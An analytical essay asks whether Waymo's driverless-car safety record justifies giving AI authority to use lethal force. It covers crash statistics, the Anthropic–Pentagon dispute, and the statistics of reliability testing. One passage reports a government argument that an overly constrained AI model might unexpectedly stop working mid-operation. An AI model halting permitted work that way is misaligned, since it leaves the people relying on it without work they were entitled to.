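# Can a safety record in driving justify giving AI authority to use lethal force?

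## The argument from safe driving to lethal authority

Driverless taxis now carry passengers on public roads, and the record of companies such as Waymo points to fewer serious crashes than human drivers have in the same places. Armed forces, for their part, already own some weapons that can pick out a target and attack it with no further action by a person, and they are working on more capable ones. Some people connect the two developments. If the public can trust software at the wheel, where a mistake can kill, perhaps armies can also trust software to decide when to use lethal force. In its strongest form the argument has four premises:

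1. AI drives with fewer serious crashes than people do.
2. This shows that AI is reliable in decisions on which lives depend.
3. That reliability carries over to the use of force.
4. People may give authority to a decision-maker that is more reliable than they are.

If all four hold, people may let AI decide whom to attack.

AI with lethal authority would control *autonomous weapons*, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by a person. The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same definition in its directive on the subject, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Only some of these weapons let an operator watch and halt an attack. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a commander can satisfy that by assessing the surroundings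 and deciding to deploy the weapon, without anyone having to approve the individual attack.

*Lethal authority* is narrower. It is permission for a system to select and attack a human target, or an object with people in it, without a person approving that attack. A weapon can be autonomous and lack this authority. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, a professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, explained to Jordan Schneider that the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on warships, can shoot down incoming missiles by algorithm. Those missiles have nobody inside, so shooting them down doesn't require lethal authority. The argument from driving matters for weapons that attack people.

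### What kind of support each premise needs

Testing Premise 1 requires a *failure rate*, which is the number of failures divided by *exposure*. Exposure is the engineering term for the amount of activity in which a failure could have occurred, such as miles driven. A raw count of crashes means little, because a fleet that hardly drives will have few crashes even if it drives badly. Suppose that a driverless fleet has 20 serious crashes in 100 million miles, or 0.2 per million miles. To judge whether that rate is good, we need a *human benchmark*, the failure rate of people doing the same task in the same conditions. If human drivers on the same streets and in the same weather have 100 serious crashes in 100 million miles, the fleet's rate is a fifth of theirs. A benchmark from icy rural roads would make the fleet look better than it is.

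Some crash statistics don't account for miles driven. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, reports in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026) that self-driving cars were hit from behind in about half of their crashes in California in 2023, compared with around 30% for human drivers. She reads this as a sign that the cars brake for obstacles that aren't there. She may well be right, but the figure is a share of crashes, not a rate per mile, and a fleet that had eliminated most other kinds of crash would also show a large share of this kind.

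The same arithmetic applies to weapons. Exposure is counted in *engagements*, each consisting of a decision to attack a target and the attack itself. A failure is a *wrongful engagement*, an attack on a person or object that the attacker should have left alone under the standard in force. The benchmark would be the rate at which soldiers make such attacks in the same conditions. Outsiders have little evidence to work with. Cummings turned to cars because armed forces do not share the problems they have using AI on the battlefield.

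Some people who have read the evidence think it settles the case for driverless cars. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon's newspaper essay that calls the cars a "public health breakthrough" and compares their record to a drug trial that doctors stop early because the drug's benefit is too clear to withhold it. Schneier says the essay sounded to him as though Waymo had paid for it. Even if the neurosurgeon is right, a drug trial settles the question only for the illness it studied, so a good driving record would not by itself justify giving AI authority to use lethal force.

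Premises 2 and 3 therefore need inference. A crash rate measures driving, so we need a reason to think it also measures the general ability to be "reliable in decisions on which lives depend." Premise 3 then applies that ability to a new setting. If anyone had a failure rate for the use of force, they could compare it with the benchmark, but they would then no longer need the driving record.

Part of the difficulty is easy to miss because "AI" refers to many kinds of software. The software that steers a taxi, an image classifier that picks out one type of tank and a language model such as Claude are different systems, and their developers train them on different data for different work. Premise 1 is about driving software, but the conclusion is about whatever system an army puts into a weapon.

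Premise 4 needs a moral argument, which a driving record can't provide. A retired judge might make fewer errors than the sitting judge but would still have no power to pass sentence. Perhaps decisions about killing differ from sentencing in this respect, and only the error rate should count, but anyone who thinks so has to argue for it.

The argument needs all four premises to be true, so it is no stronger than the weakest of them. Someone who is 95% confident of premise 1 but only 30% confident of premise 3 can be at most 30% confident that all four are true, and more safe miles driven by the cars would not raise that limit. Other evidence, such as direct tests of the weapons, could still support the conclusion.

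### Three versions of the argument

People who cite AI's driving record make claims of different strengths. The strongest is that the record alone is enough to justify giving AI lethal authority. This argument depends on the strongest form of every premise, so a good reason to doubt any one of them defeats it.

A more modest version of the argument only shifts the burden of proof. It holds that because software has outdone people at one dangerous task that seemed to call for human judgement, anyone who would keep it from another such task must say what is different about that task. Premises 2 and 3 then need only be plausible. But a critic can meet this burden by naming a relevant difference, such as an enemy who is trying to fool the system, and the advocate then needs evidence about weapons again. A critic can also reject the burden at the outset, arguing that whoever wants to field a weapon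 should show that it is safe, however safe self-driving cars have proved.

Another argument appeals to consistency and hardly depends on crash statistics. Autonomous weapons may malfunction or be hacked, but so may driverless cars, so on this view a person who accepts the cars cannot hold those faults against the weapons. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, extends the point to almost every argument against such weapons. However, one could be consistent either by trusting weapons more or by trusting cars less. The argument can rebut objections to autonomous weapons, but it provides no evidence that a weapon works.

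### Who has compared cars with weapons

Few authors make the boldest version of this argument. Most published comparisons are conditional, and several were written before driverless cars had a long safety record.

Paul Waldman's *How killer robots will save us all*, in The Week, sounds the most confident. Waldman argues that human soldiers grow tired, angry and confused, and that civilians die of their mistakes. Human drivers are no better, and more than 32,000 Americans died in car crashes in 2014. In both cases, Waldman argues, people dread a machine's rare failures and overlook ordinary human ones. Waldman allows that AI may still be much worse than people at telling real threats from imagined ones, but expects that "it's just a matter of time before it catches up". Doing without robots would lead to more deaths only once they had become better than soldiers. Waldman uses cars to illustrate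 how people react to risk and does not offer them as evidence that robots will reach that point.

In *Similar Ethical Dilemmas for Autonomous Weapon Systems and Autonomous Self-Driving Cars*, published on the website Lawfare, the law professors Anderson and Waxman (2015) predicted that automated technology will almost certainly move into military use once people widely accept that it is safer than human judgement in civilian life. Later generations, used to trusting their cars, will probably demand as a moral matter that armies use it to reduce the harms of war. This is a prediction about what people will want, and they could be wrong to want it. Anderson and Waxman left open the factual question, which they saw as largely one of "whether such systems work or not, and how well".

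Other advocates ask that autonomous weapons get a fair hearing. Kaplan (2015), in *Robot Weapons*, suggested that machines might see through the fog of war better than people can, and asked for the chance to find out. A Defense One commentary, *Think Before You Pledge Not to Build Military AI* (2018), proposed that critics judge autonomous weapons, like self-driving cars, on their net value. It described a hypothetical missile that calls off its attack when it identifies children near the target, and a swarm of small armed drones that searches buildings in Mosul, the Iraqi city that artillery and heavy bombs largely destroyed in the fight against ISIS. The commentary acknowledged that an autonomous drone will eventually attack the wrong target, for much the same reasons that a self-driving car hits a wall. Net value is a sensible test, but applying it requires a failure rate for the weapons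 and a human benchmark to compare it with, and the commentary provided neither.

By the time Schneider interviewed Horowitz in 2026, there was a driving record to cite. Schneider asked what ethical objection would remain if drones really were better than a sleep-deprived soldier, as Waymo is better than a human driver. Horowitz answered that in that case the ethical arguments against autonomous weapons are "not that persuasive", provided that a human is still responsible and accountable for the use of force and that the weapon is in fact better at hitting the specific target. The second condition assumes what premise 3 is supposed to establish.

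Opponents of giving AI lethal authority have also used the comparison. In Nautilus' *The Case Against an Autonomous Military* (2018), the physicist Sidney Perkowitz imagined an AI that chooses targets, aims and fires faster and more accurately than any soldier but lacks the wider intelligence to tell whether a target is appropriate. If an AI can have the first set of abilities without the second, a good record at handling a machine doesn't show that it can judge targets.

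Cummings goes further and treats self-driving cars as a warning. She stresses a case from San Francisco in late 2023, when a human driver struck a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a self-driving car run by the company Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then pulled over to the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cummings expects AI weapons to have similar trouble with uncertainty. She also disputes premise 1 because every operator relies on remote staff to help its cars, so people are partly responsible for the safety record. She wants governments to build physical test ranges, because the most troublesome kinds of crash were discovered only on real roads, but she does not want a ban.

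Some of her evidence is dated, since the crash categories are from 2023 and part of her case against generative AI rests on tests of GPT-4, a model from the same year. Still, the pessimistic inference from driving to weapons is easier to support than the optimistic one. One crash is enough to show that a kind of software can fail in a certain way, and weapons may well use related vision software. A low crash rate is harder to apply to weapons, because it depends on how often each situation came up on the road.

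### Amodei's objection and the dispute with the Pentagon

The most prominent recent statement against the conclusion came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells AI to the military. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons.

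This objection would lapse if someone showed that fully autonomous weapons were reliable enough. Amodei wrote of what AI could do "today", said that such weapons "may prove critical" for national defence, and offered to work with the government on making the systems more reliable. In the same statement, he rejected mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, an objection that better software would not answer.

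Amodei also objected that, without proper oversight, no one can rely on the weapons to exercise the critical judgement that professional troops show, and that the guardrails they need do not exist yet. The point about judgement is partly about reliability again. But people and institutions have to provide oversight, and a low failure rate would not create it. Someone who accepted Amodei's whole position could therefore grant premises 1 to 3 and still withhold lethal authority.

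Horowitz thought the position on language models was reasonable and probably correct, but complained that nobody knows what "fully autonomous weapons" means. Horowitz also pointed out that it is hard to work out how to test a large language model for a use like this, which leaves open how anyone would show that one is reliable.

The statement grew out of a contract dispute. The Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, wanted AI companies to permit any lawful use of their models, and Anthropic would not permit the two uses Amodei named. In late February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk. The government typically reserves that label for foreign adversaries, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*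 (2026). Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had retaliated unlawfully and struck down one designation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's supporting record "slim". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), published on 20 November, Morse judged that the full court would probably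 take it up.

The two courts decided questions about statutes and retaliation, and neither ruling gives a failure rate for any weapon. The appeals court's majority did take seriously Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. Amodei had a different worry about reliability, that a system would act when it should not. A weapon could rarely fail in one of these ways but often in the other, so anyone who calls AI "reliable" has to specify which failures they mean.

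It is not clear that the government had asked for what Anthropic refused. The Congressional Research Service noted in April that the department was not publicly known to be using any frontier model within an autonomous weapon, and Horowitz doubted that it had been seeking one. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that the dispute followed a debate over Golden Dome, a planned missile defence programme. It also reports that the technology officer, Emil Michael, said the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy according to the risk. Shooting down a missile with no one aboard would rank low on such a scale and would not require lethal authority.

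## What the driving record shows

Most of the evidence for premise 1 comes from Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average local drivers would have had over the same distance. It reports 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured anyone, 82% fewer that caused any injury and 82% fewer that set off an airbag.

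The first percentage rests on far fewer crashes than the other two. The human benchmark predicts about 58 crashes with a death or serious injury, and Waymo's cars had about 3. For crashes with any injury, it predicts about 1,020, and the cars had about 180. Waymo released these figures on 24 September 2026, and they were still its latest in early December. Waymo (2026) describes the difference of 841 injury crashes as an estimate, because nobody can observe a crash that didn't happen.

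### How Waymo compares its cars with people

Waymo's crash count comes from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. A crash counts if it injured anyone inside or outside the car, whoever was at fault. Waymo also requests the police report for serious injuries, because the figures for human drivers come from police reports.

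Waymo bases its human benchmark on state crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It counts each vehicle involved in a crash, as it does for its own fleet, rather than each crash. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so a benchmark of crashes per mile would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are in this comparison.

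Crash rates are higher in dense districts, so Waymo weights the human rate in each district by the share of its own miles driven there. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes by almost half, because NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of these crashes to the police. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about three-quarters instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct for underreporting of crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, so those comparisons may slightly understate its advantage.

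Waymo publishes a 95% confidence interval with each result, treating crashes as random events that follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts. For a fleet that has had 3 serious crashes, the interval for the underlying number runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. Against a benchmark of 58, that is a reduction of between 85% and 99%, which is large even at the low end. The interval covers only chance, so an error in the benchmark would add further uncertainty. Waymo concedes that it cannot easily put an interval on the correction for unreported crashes, and that a national estimate may not fit every city.

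Late police reports are another source of uncertainty. Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes over 170.7 million miles through December 2025, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer over 220 million miles through March. The December and June releases both imply about 3 serious crashes, which suggests that the cars drove 100 million more miles without another serious crash. That may be true, but Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" if it hasn't obtained the police report before publishing, and the newest crashes are the most likely to lack one.

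Outsiders can check much of this because Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted. In June 2025 the regulator changed which minor crashes companies must report. No human data follow the new rule, so Waymo (2025) stopped comparing its minor-damage crashes with those of human drivers. Companies must still report every crash with an injury or an airbag deployment.

### Which crashes the cars avoid

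The improvement varies widely by type of crash. These are Waymo's counts for crashes in which anyone was hurt:

| Type of crash | Predicted for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
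| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, but only about a sixth of those in the human benchmark. Cummings blamed needless braking for a similar pattern in California. However, Waymo's rate of rear-end injury crashes is only about half the human rate, so their share is larger mainly because other injury crashes fell even more. Needless braking could still have caused some of Waymo's rear-end crashes.

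*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers, using 828 driverless-car crashes from 2021 to 2024, drawn from all the companies that report to NHTSA, and a national sample of human drivers' crashes. This method doesn't need mileage data, so it can include companies that don't publish theirs, but it can't show how often their cars crash. In the more severe rear-end crashes, a driverless car ran into the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times that another vehicle ran into it. For human drivers, the ratio was one to one. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path also made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers.

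If the cars brake abruptly and so provoke other drivers into hitting them, the one-to-eight ratio makes them look safer than they are. Jang checked how often the cars were stationary at impact and found no excess in rear-end crashes, but this check would miss cars that braked hard without stopping. Jang also had a language model classify the companies' written accounts of the crashes. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed the automated car as the striking vehicle, but the model classified only 7 that way. Its classifications tended to follow the company's framing of events. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end ratio, but any finding based on the written accounts depends on how the companies described the crashes.

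### Results from other studies

Waymo researchers Kusano and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of the comparison in 2025, when the cars had driven 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments* lists its main findings, including 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians. Peer review gives some assurance about the method, which Waymo still uses, but the study isn't independent.

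Insurance claims come closer to measuring fault than a count of all crashes does, because people claim against the party they think is liable. In 2024, the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers over 3.8 million miles, and no bodily-injury claims, though that is a short distance for judging injuries. A second study covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. When it compared the cars with human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than older ones, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, so modern equipment explains little of the difference.

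The most independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses the same federal crash reports as Waymo but adjusts differently for human crashes that go unreported. Waymo raises the human count to include them, while IIHS researchers cut the automated-car crashes to those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They kept a crash if an airbag went off, for example, and dropped it if someone complained of pain but left the scene. This left only 22% of the 736 crashes, including 64 from Waymo's driverless operation.

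Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). IIHS found 81% fewer crashes with injuries, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. The agreement between two teams using different methods is reassuring, although both depend on Waymo for the mileage and crash reports.

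The Waymo and IIHS results agree less closely on individual cities. The first three columns of figures below come from Waymo and cover crashes with any injury, while the last comes from IIHS and covers all crashes that a person would have reported.

| Area | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Difference | IIHS, all reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
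| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 | −84% | +4% |
| Atlanta | 6.44 | 0.81 | −87% | not studied |

IIHS had data on few miles in Austin, so its result there means little. The San Francisco results are harder to explain, because Waymo's own data show the largest reduction there, while IIHS found one of the smallest. Part of the reason may be that police records in California miss many crashes with only property damage, which makes human drivers there look safer than they are. But the same should be true in Los Angeles, where IIHS found a reduction of 71%. The studies also cover different years and kinds of crash. The cars seem to be safer than human drivers in San Francisco on either measure, but it's unclear by how much.

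Waymo's injury rate varies little from city to city, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate more than triples between Phoenix and San Francisco. The percentage reduction for a city therefore depends mostly on how often human drivers crash there. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but the benchmark predicts only about two there, so drivers no better than average would have had none by chance about one time in seven.

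### What the comparison leaves out

The company is fairly open about the limits of its data. Its cars have not driven far enough for a separate statistical test of fatal crashes, so it counts deaths together with serious injuries. The comparison covers only surface streets because the cars have driven few freeway miles so far. None of the cities gets much snow. The company can't adjust for the time of day, although human crash rates rise late at night. Quartz (2026), citing outside analysts, adds that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

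The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That comparison is right for a city deciding whether to admit the cars, because those drivers are on its roads. It is less useful for judging how the software compares with a sober and attentive person. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for such people on public roads, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

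Some of the safety gain comes from cars driving empty. Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), and an empty car has no occupants to injure. Jang compared 167 driverless crashes with human ones and found that 28% of the driverless crashes injured someone, against 66% of the human ones. Among driverless cars with people inside, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about two-fifths of the gap. These figures measure the severity of crashes, not their number. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes also fell by 82%. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

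The published figures don't separate the software's contribution from that of the remote staff, who can give a car information when it encounters something unusual. They don't separate software versions either. Waymo pools all its driverless miles to date, because dividing them would leave too few crashes in each group to compare. A new version could be worse than the last in some respect without changing the total much.

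### Failures in unusual situations

In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Afterwards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out, because the software had wrongly classified the car as being in the bus's way. The feature that makes cars clear a path for buses had existed before the release without causing this behaviour. The cars received 12 citations between late September and mid-November, but hit nobody.

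Waymo updated every affected car by 17 November 2025. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a query a year later into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after that date. A query is not a finding of fault. Waymo says it has received no such citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Passing a school bus illegally without hitting anyone is not a crash, so none of these incidents affects the crash rate.

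On 23 January 2026, near an elementary school in Santa Monica, a Waymo car with no safety operator struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) announces an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough, given that it was drop-off time and other children and a crossing guard were nearby. A human driver might well have hit the child too, but the regulator is asking whether a careful driver would already have slowed down. Average crash rates can't show that for a single case.

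A different fault appeared in April 2026, when an unoccupied Waymo car came to deep floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected the water and slowed down but drove on. The fault was in the software's response, not the sensors. Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from such roads when flooding was likely. This narrowed the *operational design domain*, the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to operate. The restriction is a sensible way to protect the public, but it means the safety record comes partly from the company's choice of where not to drive.

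Waymo's cars have had the most trouble with closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six occasions in April when cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place, but on 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo then suspended freeway driving, updated the software in June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The remedy included more remote assistance for cars that enter a construction zone.

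After the problem came back, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department cited three cars that had entered construction zones near Burlingame and another that tried to get past a highway patrol car slowing traffic. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, reports that two more recalls followed within days. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, explains that they cover all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when a police officer signals by hand. Waymo said that it knew of no collisions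 or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still working on a remedy.

These failures do not refute the crash statistics. The statistics cover only surface streets, so they exclude the freeway incidents, and passing a school bus is not a crash. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and Waymo's safety board considered how often they do so before deciding on the recall. The recall report gives no rate for human drivers or for Waymo's cars, so it doesn't show which do better.

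An average can hide patterns in these cases. Many involved a temporary or human instruction that overrides the ordinary rules of the road, such as a stop arm, a line of cones or an officer's raised hand. Because the cars share software, a fault can also appear across the fleet at once. Seven human drivers would be unlikely to make the same mistake at roadworks in the same area on the same day unless the signs were bad.

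### The claim that the record supports

Premise 1, that AI drives with fewer serious crashes than people do, is broader than the evidence. Only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, so the record can't establish that other companies' cars are safer than people, let alone AI in general. Through June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars, with remote staff available, had about 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than average local drivers. That comparison covers surface streets in the parts of five snow-free American areas where the cars operated. The reduction was larger for crashes with serious injury or death, counted together, and was probably at least 85%.

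## How many trials it takes to show that a rare failure is rare

Waymo's cars have had about 180 injury crashes, which is enough to estimate a rate, but only about 3 that killed or seriously injured anyone. The rarer a failure is, the less a clean record means, because even a dangerous system will usually get through a short test without failing. The same arithmetic gives the minimum testing needed to support a claim about how rarely a car or a weapon fails.

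### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each trial, where a trial might be a mile of driving or a single engagement. Suppose too that the trials are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another no more likely. The chance of no failure in one trial is 1 − p, and in n trials it is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record, set

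(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*: if no failure occurs in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A system that completes 300 trials without a failure might still fail once in every 100 trials.

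Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% means a clean record would turn up at most 5% of the time if the true failure rate were above the bound. It is not the probability that the true rate lies below the bound. That probability depends on both the test record and what an assessor had reason to believe before the test.

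If failures do occur, the Poisson distribution gives the bound. When a system would average λ failures over the whole record, the chance of seeing none is e^−λ and the chance of seeing exactly one is λe^−λ. For a record with one failure, the bound is the λ at which one or fewer would turn up only 5% of the time. That means e^−λ(1 + λ) = 0.05, so λ is 4.74 and the bound on the rate is 4.74/n. The other rows of this table come from the same method:

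| Failures seen | Bound on λ | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 4,740 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 7,750 | 77,500 |

These bounds are one-sided, so the figure for three failures is a little lower than 8.8, the upper limit of a two-sided interval like Waymo's.

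The first row gives the minimum number of trials, and a good system can easily fail during them. A system that fails on average once in 2,000 trials, half as often as a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. To pass this test about three times in four, it would need a failure rate one-tenth of the limit.

### Why a driving record can settle injuries but not deaths

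*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the policy research organisation RAND, contains the best-known use of this calculation. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no worse. With one death, they would need about 435 million. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate was no worse.

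Real fleets do have failures, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far cars must drive to estimate their failure rate. The relative uncertainty in a count shrinks with the square root of the number of failures, so estimating a rate to within 20% takes (1.96/0.2)², or 96, failures. At the human rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, but 96 injuries would take only 125 million. Confirming a small improvement takes even more driving. If a fleet's death rate were 20% below the human rate, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing that its rate was lower. If the rate were only 5% lower, it would need 215 billion.

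Waymo's 271.3 million miles fall between these requirements. By the same formula, its roughly 180 injury crashes are enough to estimate its injury rate to within about 15%, and the human benchmark of about 1,020 crashes is far outside that range. Over the same distance, a fleet as deadly as the 2013 national average would kill about three people, and one half as deadly would kill one or two. Either fleet could easily have one or two deaths, so we could not tell them apart by counting deaths.

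Waymo's total is close to the 275 million miles in RAND's minimum, but some of the serious crashes it reports may have been fatal, which would raise the requirement. The minimum also depends on which national death rate is used. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which would cut the minimum to about 224 million miles. A national average also includes freeways and motorcycles, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. The fall in serious crashes is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but that is an inference from serious crashes to fatal ones.

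The timescales in Kalra and Paddock's RAND paper now look too pessimistic. The paper imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, which would take 400 years to cover 8.8 billion miles. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion in 2025, questioned the limit of 100 cars and calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would need 14 years. Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter, and at that rate would need more than 40 years. In the same discussion, Phil Koopman (2025), who has written two books on the safety of autonomous vehicles, called the RAND paper dated because later work has found further limits to what mileage can show. A larger fleet would cover the distance sooner but would not remove those limits.

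### Why testing alone cannot establish very high reliability

Aerospace engineers had worked through the same problem long before RAND did. Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that *Driving to Safety* cites neither of the two main papers, both published in 1993.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a computer that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A computer that just met this limit would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

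Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined two shortcuts. One was to fix each fault as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The other shortcut was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority output. If three versions each failed once in a million inputs, and failed independently, the majority would be wrong about three times in a trillion. Showing that they fail independently would take as much testing as the shortcut was meant to avoid.

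The second paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), reached a similar conclusion about combinations of evidence. Testing, redundancy and good engineering practice together supported stronger claims than any of them alone, but often fell several orders of magnitude short of the requirement. Society could then respond by refusing to use such a system, using it with limited confidence, or openly making a political choice about risk and accepting a weaker requirement. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini thought the basic message still held, but complained that readers had credited them with a fixed limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and the evidence about it.

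Testing weapons can still be useful despite this result. A few thousand trials could in principle show that a weapon makes no more than 1 wrongful engagement in 1,000, which is a far less demanding target than the one for aircraft. That rate may still be too high, because it would mean about ten wrongful attacks in 10,000 engagements.

### What simulation and scenario tests can add

Simulation offers far more trials than the real world can. By 2020 Waymo had driven more than 10 billion simulated miles and 20 million real ones (Zhao and colleagues, 2020). Simulation helps most with software that makes few decisions. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a day could be shown to meet the aircraft target after 1.32 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. Even a weapon that seldom attacks may not fit this description, because its vision software has to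 interpret a constant stream of images.

Running tests faster helps only if testers can also tell whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli warned that checking often takes longer than running the program. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that cheap computing had eased the statistical problem, so confidence now depended more on whether the simulated environment and the method for recognising failures were trustworthy.

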